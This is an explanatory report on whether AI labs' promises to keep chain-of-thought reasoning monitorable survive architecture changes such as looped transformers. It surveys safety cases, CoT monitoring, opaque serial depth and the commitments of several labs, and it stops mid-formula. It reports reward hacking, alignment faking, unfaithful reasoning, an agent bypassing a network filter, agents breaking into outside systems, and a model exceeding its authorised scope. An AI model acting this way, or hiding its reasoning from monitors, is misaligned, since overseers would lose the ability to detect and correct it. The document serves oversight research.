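# Whether AI laboratories' safety commitments hold when model architectures change: the case of readable reasoning

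## Safety cases and readable reasoning: the background

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now commonly write out their reasoning in ordinary text before they answer a question or take an action. The companies that build them check this text for signs of misconduct, usually with the help of other models, and cite it when they argue that their models are safe enough to use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar of our safety cases". Monitorability is how well an overseer can identify specified properties of a model's behaviour, such as harmful intent. OpenAI has so far relied partly on written reasoning to achieve it.

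Several laboratories have made public statements about keeping this reasoning readable. When they made them, nearly all leading models used the same basic design, the transformer, and the readability depends in part on that design. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). It then became a practical question how far the earlier statements could be relied on.

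### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Other industries have since adopted it, including car manufacturing, healthcare and offshore energy.

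Every safety case starts from a claim, for example that an aircraft's propeller will survive a collision with a bird. The evidence might be the record of a test in which engineers fired birds at a propeller. The argument is the reasoning for why this test, on this propeller, supports the claim. The case holds only within a stated context, here the speeds and bird sizes that the designers had in mind. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in which a top-level goal branches into smaller goals until each branch ends in a reference to data.

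The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template for AI systems in which the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. This omission matters a good deal when a design changes, because the test results come from the old model and only the argument contains the assumptions needed to apply them to the new one. Unless someone has written those assumptions down, people are unlikely to notice when one no longer holds.

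In the established industries, engineers begin a system's safety case early in design and revise it until the system is decommissioned. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers use the term but follow much less of the method. Developers tend to write the case after training, to justify a release by pointing to tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft, by comparison, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and a test flight without a crash is a small part of the proof. Feakins and colleagues say that before development begins, managers should weigh decisions such as whether to use a novel architecture that performs better but obscures the model's reasoning. Without this work, a safety case risks becoming "paper safety", a document that merely justifies a choice already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has gone further and argued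 that developers should drop safety cases and concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues think his complaint is fair when applied to the AI version of the method but describes the original poorly.

For AI models the argument usually takes one of four forms, which Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, takes over from earlier work by Joshua Clymer and colleagues:

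- inability: the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe;
- control: the model may be capable of it, but safeguards would stop it;
- trustworthiness: the model could do it and reliably will not choose to;
- deference: another AI system, which people have reason to trust, vouches for the model.

Up to late 2025, developers had relied mostly on inability arguments, which are the easiest to establish. These arguments stop holding as models become more capable. Control and trustworthiness arguments then need some way to see what a model is about to do, and written reasoning provides one.

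### How a model comes to write out its reasoning

A transformer is a neural network made of a stack of layers. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer updates those numbers, drawing on the numbers for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The software then adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again to produce the next. Each run is called a forward pass.

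A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a reasoning model writes for itself, token by token, before it answers or acts. Researchers first produced chains of thought by asking ordinary language models to think out loud, and found that the answers improved. Developers of reasoning models now train for this with reinforcement learning. The model receives a problem, often one with a checkable answer such as a mathematics question, and writes a chain of thought followed by an answer. If the answer is right, training makes similar chains of thought more likely.

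In the pure form of this training, nobody grades the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a July 2025 position paper revised that December, starts from this fact. Developers train a model's answers to look helpful and harmless, so an answer is a poor place to look for bad intentions. The chain of thought is not directly trained this way, so it may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

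### Why the text might reveal misconduct

CoT monitoring means reading the chain of thought, usually with another model, to detect misconduct. When the monitor flags a passage, the developer can block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" while exploiting a flaw in their training, and one that wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. Researchers have also used chains of thought to find models that only pretended to share their developers' goals, and to notice when a faulty test had spoiled a result. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

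Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work. The first is necessity, meaning that a model cannot solve hard tasks without writing its reasoning down. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write their reasoning down even when they don't need to.

Transformers need written reasoning for some tasks because of how information moves through them. Within a forward pass, information moves up the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down. A result computed in the top layer can reach the bottom layer only by becoming a token and entering the next pass as input. Suppose a model has *L* layers and writes *T* tokens, and count each layer as one step. The longest chain of steps it can carry out, each depending on the one before, is roughly *L* × *T*, but it can carry out only about *L* of them in a row without passing through a written token. A model with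 100 layers that writes 2,000 tokens could therefore carry out a chain of about 200,000 steps, but no more than about 100 in a row without writing a token. If a task needs a longer unwritten chain than that, the model has to put intermediate results into the text, which serves as its working memory much as paper does for a person doing long division.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) names the unwritten stretch of reasoning "opaque serial depth" and gives a way to calculate an upper bound on it. In a standard transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues also note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026).

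This establishes that information passes through the text, but not that people can understand it, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues argue that models begin with a strong tendency to use words as people do, because they first learn to predict enormous quantities of human writing. Since this tendency comes from training, the architecture doesn't guarantee it, and later training can erode it.

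Propensity has no comparable theory behind it. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) called it the more empirical of the two reasons and said that models often fail to keep something out of their chain of thought even when instructed to. In March 2026 OpenAI published supporting evidence that leading models scored low on CoT controllability, a measure of how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own chain of thought. The company took this as a sign that models might also be unable to hide their reasoning from a monitor. The finding was soon outdated. On reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% and 1.7% for two earlier models, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

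The two reasons differ most in how much evidence a clean chain of thought provides. If a harmful plan requires long reasoning, and the model cannot do long reasoning without writing it down, then a chain of thought with no trace of the plan is substantial evidence that there was none. It is not proof, because the model might write down only the innocent parts. If a model merely tends to write its reasoning down, a clean chain of thought is much weaker evidence. Korbak and colleagues concede that monitoring in such cases can catch some misbehaviour but does not provide strong evidence of safety. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

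Schulz builds a two-part safety case on the idea that a model may need written reasoning to do something dangerous. The developer first shows that the model cannot do the dangerous thing without it, which is itself a small inability case. The developer then shows that a monitor would catch the reasoning that makes the dangerous thing possible. Schulz's example is a model that copies itself out of the company's servers. The chain of thought need not be complete or honest, provided that the model cannot plan its escape without the monitor noticing. Any route to catastrophe that bypasses readable reasoning needs a separate safety case.

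That tolerance matters because chains of thought leave a great deal out. Anthropic gave two models hints to test questions and checked whether they mentioned a hint when it had changed their answer. One model did so in 25% of cases and the other in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Korbak replies to such results that researchers have concentrated on tasks for which the model did not need a chain of thought, so the written reasoning can be just for show. A simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, presents a bigger problem for monitoring. One OpenAI model checked another's records for violations, and missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, Exame reports. OpenAI has not published the number of records or an explanation, and the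 two models came from the same family, so the figure may not carry over to other pairs. The result does show that a plausible written rationale can mislead a reader.

### How a new architecture undoes the argument

The calculation with *L* and *T* holds only while tokens are the sole route from the top of the stack to the bottom. Designers can add another route, as in a looped transformer, which passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it produces the next word. With enough repetitions, a model can carry out long chains of reasoning in these internal states, which researchers call latent reasoning. It then no longer needs to write out its reasoning for tasks that fit within those repetitions. This can happen without anyone training the model to hide its reasoning, so a laboratory could fully keep a promise never to grade the chain of thought and still lose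 the main reason for trusting it.

The size of the loss depends on the design. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that continued scaling of standard transformers would raise opaque serial depth slowly, while some latent-reasoning designs could raise it greatly. The need for a chain of thought can also shrink without a change of architecture. OpenAI found that models that start out better at predicting text can do more reasoning without one.

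Korbak and colleagues list novel architectures as one of four threats to readable reasoning, and in his talk Korbak called the move to them "probably most worrying". A second threat is larger-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers whether or not the reasoning is legible, so the text may drift away from ordinary English. Developers might also supervise the chain of thought directly, for instance by rewarding short or inoffensive reasoning, and so produce text that no longer reflects how the model decides. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has said it will not apply such pressure to its frontier models. Finally, training the answer to please people can also change the reasoning, because the same network writes both.

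### What the paper asks of developers

Korbak and colleagues make three recommendations to the companies that build the most advanced models:

1. Develop effective, standardised evaluations of CoT monitorability.
2. Run them periodically and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the documents that developers issue about a model's testing and safety.
3. Take monitorability into account, alongside other evaluations, when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

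The paper uses architecture as an example under the last of these. It says developers "might consider" whether to proceed with a design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and might record the decision in the system card if they deploy it. It does not ask them to avoid such designs. In another example, a developer may accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment (how well a model's aims match what its developers intend). The paper also warns that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its current form could hinder better safety measures.

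The paper's recommendations are not binding. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Scale AI and Magic, as well as researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several independent organisations. They state in a first-page note that their views are their own and not necessarily those of their employers. Both first authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, later worked at OpenAI, which dismissed them and another author, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that the three had raised concerns about the readability of the company's models. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three dispute this account.

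Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is also an author of the paper, as Constantin pointed out when the argument over Astra began. His authorship did not commit OpenAI to anything. A promise that a laboratory makes in its own name can bind it, if only by putting its reputation at stake, but the laboratory holds most of the evidence on whether it has kept that promise: the design of the model, the records of its training and the unedited chains of thought. How, then, could an outsider tell whether a laboratory is keeping a promise about readable reasoning?

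## What laboratories have promised, and what they did when a promise became costly

When news reports in September 2026 described GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if this was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Others reacted similarly. Yet no major laboratory appears to have committed in writing to respecting that line. The laboratories had made other promises, mostly in softer terms, and those are the starting point for judging whether OpenAI kept its word.

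### Four kinds of promise and five questions

An architecture commitment is a promise not to build or train certain kinds of model, for example any model that loops its internal states more than a fixed number of times. A process commitment is a promise about how a laboratory trains its models, and the usual example is a promise not to reward or penalise the chain of thought. An outcome commitment is a promise that a model will meet a stated standard of monitorability, however the laboratory builds it. A disclosure commitment is a promise to publish specified evidence or show it to outsiders.

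A new architecture affects each kind of commitment differently. An architecture commitment helps only if its drafters foresaw the new design. A process commitment leaves a laboratory free to adopt a design that removes the need for written reasoning. An outcome commitment covers every design, but someone has to measure the outcome, and the measurement may be poor. Disclosure does not by itself preserve readable reasoning, but it may let outsiders notice its loss early enough to object.

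Five questions show how much a given promise is worth:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What does it oblige them to do?
3. At what threshold does it take effect?
4. What exceptions does it allow?
5. What follows if they break it?

Under a rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026, the company halts a process that its monitoring has flagged unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The rule has a clear duty, time limit and exception, but no penalty for ignoring it.

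Even so, the rule does little to protect monitorability, because it applies only after the monitor raises an alert. If a model's reasoning reveals less, the monitor will raise fewer alerts, and OpenAI could follow the rule while seeing less and less of what its models do.

### What the industry recommends

The most direct industry statement on architecture is a short brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, issued in January 2026. The Forum recommends four norms:

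- Developers should create standard evaluations of monitorability and report the results in model cards, as appropriate.
- All else equal, they should avoid training chains of thought to "look nice".
- All else equal, they should "prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning". This norm lasts until interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings directly, give similar insight.
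- They should let monitorability scores guide their choices of algorithms, data and architectures.

The third norm is the closest thing to the red line Adler had in mind, but it is weak. It is a non-binding recommendation from the Forum, and it sets no limit on how much reasoning a model may do internally. A model that loops a few times still has to write out long reasoning, so its developer could claim to have followed the norm. A developer whose model loops hundreds of times could not claim that, but could reply that all else was not equal. Laboratories adopt new architectures because they perform better, so all else will rarely be equal when the norm matters.

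The Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. Its example is process supervision, in which developers reward a model for sound reasoning steps as well as right answers. This trains the chain of thought, but it could also make the model safer, and the Forum accepts that it might be the right choice even if it made the reasoning somewhat harder to monitor. The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish raw chains of thought, which limits the evidence the public can see, because public scrutiny would tempt companies to clean up the text.

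Some OpenAI researchers wanted a firmer commitment than the laboratories had made. During the argument over Astra, Tomek Korbak, then at the company, wrote that he would love frontier laboratories to agree never to train a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model. He added that Astra was not such a model. Jasmine Wang, his colleague at the time, called for several laboratories to commit to avoiding neuralese, the informal name for extended reasoning in a model's internal states instead of in readable text.

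OpenAI has been more definite about training, promising to put no direct pressure on the chains of thought of its frontier models. This is a commitment about process, and it is hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company is "fairly confident" that there were no "significant" direct pressures of this kind. Both qualifiers are sensible, because a laboratory can break such a promise by accident. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had applied such pressure unintentionally.

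Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and tool use. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions. As reasoning blends with them, it becomes less clear which text is covered by a promise to leave the chain of thought alone.

### "Beyond a limit"

OpenAI's main outcome commitment appears in the Astra system card, published with the model on 3 September 2026, which also reported a fall in monitorability. The company writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning new ways to show that the good behaviour a model learned in training carries over to situations unlike those it trained on.

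The "we" in the sentence is OpenAI, but the company does not say who inside it would decide that a model had gone too far. OpenAI had just reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with its previous models. By writing "further", it accepts that decrease and limits the promise to what comes after it.

It is less clear what must not degrade. OpenAI tests three monitors: one that reads the chain of thought, one that sees only the model's actions and outputs, and one that sees everything. For Astra, the first and third generally did worse than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the second did better. "Monitoring" could refer to the performance of any of these monitors, or to some average. OpenAI also says it need not rely on the chain of thought at all to maintain monitorability. It could use activation monitoring, which reads the model's internal numerical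 states, or confessions, in which a model reports its own misconduct, or a combination of methods.

In this sentence, OpenAI describes the threshold only as "a limit", without specifying a number, the test that would measure it or a date for choosing it. The exception lifts even this limit if the company finds new evidence that the model is well aligned, but OpenAI does not say how strong the evidence must be or who would judge it. It also does not say what refusing to "accept" a decline involves. It could mean stopping a training run, withholding a release, keeping the model for internal use or adding safeguards and continuing.

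Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monitor reading only the chain of thought catches 70% of test violations by one model and 50% by its successor. OpenAI could say that its limit was 40%, that the monitor that sees everything still catches nearly all violations, or that a new way of reading internal states shows the successor to be well aligned. Any of these claims might be true, and even a good reason to proceed. But an outsider who has only the published sentence cannot show that OpenAI broke its promise.

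The wording has some merit. Monitorability varies with the task and the length of the reasoning, so a figure chosen hastily could be wrong. The exception also makes sense in principle, because monitoring is a way to find out whether a model behaves well, and a better way would be welcome. The sentence does not depend on a particular design, so it applies to looped models as readily as to standard ones. It could become a strong commitment if it included a test and a number.

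OpenAI does not appear to have attached either by the end of November 2026. It said in the system card that it would share more about its approach in the coming months. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped laboratories would slow down voluntarily until the industry had common safety standards. In an essay of 22 November, he asked developers to agree on measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold (summarised in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

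On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed capability thresholds that a developer may cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Altman and Brockman say that the criteria for passing the first threshold "should focus on monitorability", but they give no figure for either the threshold or the monitoring. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

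The proposal may be hard to satisfy. OpenAI had found that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at reasoning without written text, so a model that reaches a perplexity threshold is likely to be harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models. Its developer would have to show that monitoring works at that same point.

The proposal also changes who is bound. The September sentence applied to OpenAI regardless of what its rivals did. In the November post, Altman and Brockman call for shared standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind, but they do not say whether OpenAI would hold itself to the criteria if others refused. The only commitment they state outright is to forgo superintelligence if building it would mean people gave up control of their own future. This is a serious promise, but it has the same gap as the September one, because they do not say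 how anyone would recognise that people were giving up control.

### OpenAI's formal frameworks

OpenAI's more formal commitments are broader, and readable reasoning plays a small part in them. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers released models and, in some cases, internally used models that pose a risk of circumventing oversight. Covering internal use matters because a laboratory may use a powerful model for its own work long before releasing it.

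OpenAI's framework sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. At Tier 3, people can no longer count on monitoring, even of the chain of thought, to show whether the model is escaping their control. These definitions treat lost monitorability as a danger in itself, which few public documents do. But OpenAI calls most of the tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

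The framework's rule on deployment is firmer. If the remaining risk from a model exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI again decides what counts as acceptable, and it describes its decision about capability thresholds as a holistic judgment on all the available evidence. It also undertakes to document why it considers a risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. This provision could matter a good deal when an architecture changes, because a developer that relies on written reasoning could list such a change among those conditions. However, the provision does not commit OpenAI to publishing this record.

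When OpenAI (2026) introduced the new document, it explained that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages its most serious risks. On 28 September the company added *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the post its November study links to when it calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. That description identifies what the safety argument rests on, but does not by itself oblige anyone to act if monitorability weakens. The same is true of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which calls preserving the monitorability of chains of thought "a core goal of the research program", because OpenAI could miss that goal without breaking a promise.

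### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models, has dealt with hidden misconduct without requiring readable reasoning. Once models became sufficiently capable at AI research, the 2025 version required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks "from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explaining how it had reduced them "to acceptable levels". Chains of thought could provide evidence for this case, but so could other sources. In February 2026 the company replaced that version with v3.0, which centres on published safety roadmaps and risk reports and so relies more on disclosure.

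Google DeepMind came closer to the subject in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, which suggested automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as an early safeguard against deception. The framework added that other measures might be needed once models could reason effectively in ways that nobody can monitor, but it left open what the company would do then. It provided that when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review and approve a response plan, but it did not specify in advance what the plan must contain.

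Neither Meta nor xAI appears to have published a commitment on readable reasoning. xAI did make a numerical commitment on a related property, honesty. In its August 2025 risk framework, it committed to deploying models only if they were dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This shows that a company can attach a figure to an outcome commitment, but the figure also has to be demanding, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would meet xAI's.

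The table compares the main texts. "None stated" describes the wording discussed here, and other documents or laws may add consequences.

| Text | Whom it binds | What it requires | Threshold | Exceptions | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra system card | OpenAI | No further degradation of monitoring | "A limit", with no number | New ways to demonstrate alignment generalization | None stated |
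| OpenAI, governance framework | OpenAI, for covered models | No deployment above acceptable risk | The company's judgment | Further measures that reduce the risk | Depends on the law |
| Frontier Model Forum, architecture norm | Nobody | Prefer designs that need written reasoning | No limit on internal reasoning | "All else equal"; other considerations | None stated |
| Anthropic, policy v3.0 | Anthropic | Safety roadmaps and risk reports | No standard for readable reasoning | No pause without a significant lead | None stated |
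| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Google DeepMind | Review and approval of a response plan | Alert thresholds | None stated | None stated |

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

The exception in Anthropic's row is new. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company pledged to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements in time. Other companies later adopted similar language. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three such policies in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient.

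Version 3.0 dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stops to put safeguards in place while others go ahead without them, the least careful developers will set the pace. The developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might be less safe.

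The argument has some force, because the risk comes from the whole industry and a pause by one company does not stop the others. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and a promise to pause matters most when a competitor is close behind, since that is when a company would least want to pause. The new wording does not require Anthropic to pause in that case. Whether it must pause now depends on its rivals' progress as well as on the danger of its own model, and outsiders cannot easily tell how large a lead Anthropic believes it has.

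Anthropic changed the old rule publicly rather than breaking it in secret, and METR had noted that companies might update these policies as they learned more about the risks. But a laboratory that can revise its policy can exempt itself from any commitment in it. Readers who apply the five questions to a laboratory's promise should also ask how easily the laboratory can change the promise and how much notice it must give.

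### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped work several times that year, in most cases without a published rule that clearly required it to. The first case was small. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published by OpenAI on 20 July, describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. After seeing these failures, OpenAI decided to pause access. It built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

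In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to look for more evidence of alignment, and restarted the large run on 28 August.

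OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards. The first was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework.

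The second reason connects the pause to a written commitment. In the April 2025 version of that framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The Astra system card confirms that the framework required safeguards even for internal use of the model, and that OpenAI paused work that did not yet comply. This is the clearest case of the company stopping work because of an earlier written commitment. The two-week pause is less closely tied to the framework, because the evidence about Astra was still preliminary, the company was also responding to Hugging Face, and nothing it had published called for a two-week pause or for holding back one particular run.

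By 25 September OpenAI had announced another pause, covering nearly all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to events. It said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left it to decide when the pause would end.

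A few days later, OpenAI made the decision with the most visible commercial cost. It shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision fits the general rule against deploying models with unacceptable risk. But OpenAI had not published a minimum score for staying within scope that a model must reach before release, so this decision too looks like a judgment made at the time.

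OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It has not published an estimate, but a company that stops training its best models while its rivals continue clearly puts itself at a disadvantage. These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes accept such a disadvantage. They are weaker evidence that the company will keep its written commitments, because a company that stops voluntarily could decide differently next time.

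None of the pauses enforced the limit on monitorability, either. OpenAI paused after break-ins, unexpected failures, a cyber threshold and a model that exceeded its authority. But it released Astra, whose main recorded weakness was lower monitorability. It argued that Astra respected safety and security restrictions better than its predecessor, and it extended misalignment monitoring to all external use with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. This may have been a reasonable tradeoff, but OpenAI made it before any limit existed that could have ruled it out.

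### A promise of access

Disclosure can also hurt a company by exposing its secrets and mistakes. On 12 September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each receives some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what its assessment needs.

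In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that giving them access to selected material falls short of Altman's pledge, because employees have more access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord that it and other companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the company is probably retreating from that stronger promise, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

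Two weeks later, OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity had changed over time. It described the data as competitively sensitive and said it was releasing them to help establish a shared measure of progress.

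## How an architecture can hide reasoning, and how to measure it

The Frontier Model Forum's norm on architecture does not limit internal reasoning, and setting a limit would require a unit to measure that reasoning. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, proposed such a unit. It is easier to judge with an understanding of how information moves through a standard transformer and through the designs that might replace it.

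### What can happen between two written tokens

In a standard transformer, internal states only move up through the layers. This holds even when the model draws on earlier tokens, because each such step also takes the information up one layer. In a model with three layers, information reaches the top after three steps, so the longest chain of dependent steps is three. A million tokens of context would let the model do more computation in parallel but would not lengthen that chain.

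The software keeps most of the earlier states in the key-value cache, where later tokens can draw on them. But Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call this stored work "depth-frozen", because later tokens can use a result from layer 40 only in the layers above 40. The cache does not hold the top layer's output. Only the token goes back to the bottom layer, where all the layers can work on it again.

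A token can carry far less information than a model's internal state. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token can carry at most 18 bits. Each of the model's internal states consists of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, which is 1,024 times as much. Engineers consider this limit wasteful, because the model has to discard nearly everything it has computed or work it out again at the next token. But the limit is useful to people who monitor models, because it gives them a place to inspect what the model passes on.

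For some problems, extra parallel computation does not make up for a limit on sequential steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, gives the example of planning a series of decisions under uncertainty. If some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, no computation with few sequential steps can solve that problem in general, so a network should struggle to do much planning in one pass. Redwood Research expects a model to struggle in the same way with the schemes that worry it most, such as starting an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company, because the model would have to develop and revise a strategy. It accepts that some harmful actions do not need such reasoning.

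### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer lifts the limit by sending internal states back through layers they have already passed, a technique also called recurrent depth. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built such a model with 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained it on about 800 billion tokens.

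The model has eight layers. The first two turn the text into internal states. The next four form a core that runs repeatedly, each time receiving its own previous output and the original input. The last two turn the result into a prediction. With 32 repetitions, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the parameters of only eight. The researchers varied the number of repetitions at random during training so that users could later choose how many to run.

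More repetitions helped most on problems that take several steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved none with one repetition and 42% with 32, under the more lenient of two scoring rules. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, it came close to its best score with eight repetitions. Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that ran the core only once. After each had trained on 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved about 10% of the GSM8K problems and the other model about 2%.

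The looped model did far more computation per token than its twin, so some of the gap may come from the extra computation rather than from looping itself. The GSM8K prompts also contained worked solutions, which encouraged the model to write out its steps. The experiment therefore shows that internal repetition adds to what a model can do, but not how much written reasoning that repetition could replace.

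A model like this has several advantages. It can learn from ordinary text, without long demonstrations of reasoning. It has few parameters for the amount of computation it does, so the chips that train it spend less time exchanging data. Geiping and colleagues also hope that it will capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking. That possibility is worrying for anyone who relies on reading the model's words to follow its reasoning.

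Repeating layers has mixed effects on memory use and speed. As *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out, it takes up none of the model's context, while a written chain of thought takes up more with every step. But each repetition delays the next token, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that in a standard implementation the key-value cache grows in proportion to the number of loops. That can make heavy looping impractical on devices with little memory. Geiping and colleagues reduced memory use by overwriting old entries in the cache. Keeping only four repetitions' worth did not lower their model's score on a test of conversation.

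The model could also stop looping once another repetition barely changed its prediction. It then ran 3.5 more repetitions on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. The amount of unwritten computation in such a model varies from token to token, so a single figure for the whole model would have to be a maximum or an average.

Looping has already moved beyond university research. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab runs the middle layers of its Inkling 2 Mini model three times for every token.

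### Carrying internal states to the next token

A looped model still has to reduce its result to one token before it starts on the next, however many times it repeats its layers. Other designs pass the internal state itself to the next step. In COCONUT, which Meta researchers proposed in 2024, the model doesn't choose a token while it is reasoning. It uses its top-layer state directly as the next input, so it produces no readable text until it switches back to writing tokens.

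The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the text and adds a second channel beside it. The software picks a token as usual. The model then combines that token with the top-layer state from which the token came, and feeds the combination in at the bottom. In symbols, if *h* is the state and *e* the numbers that represent the token, the next input is

(*W*ₕ*h*) ⊙ σ(*W*ₑ*e*)

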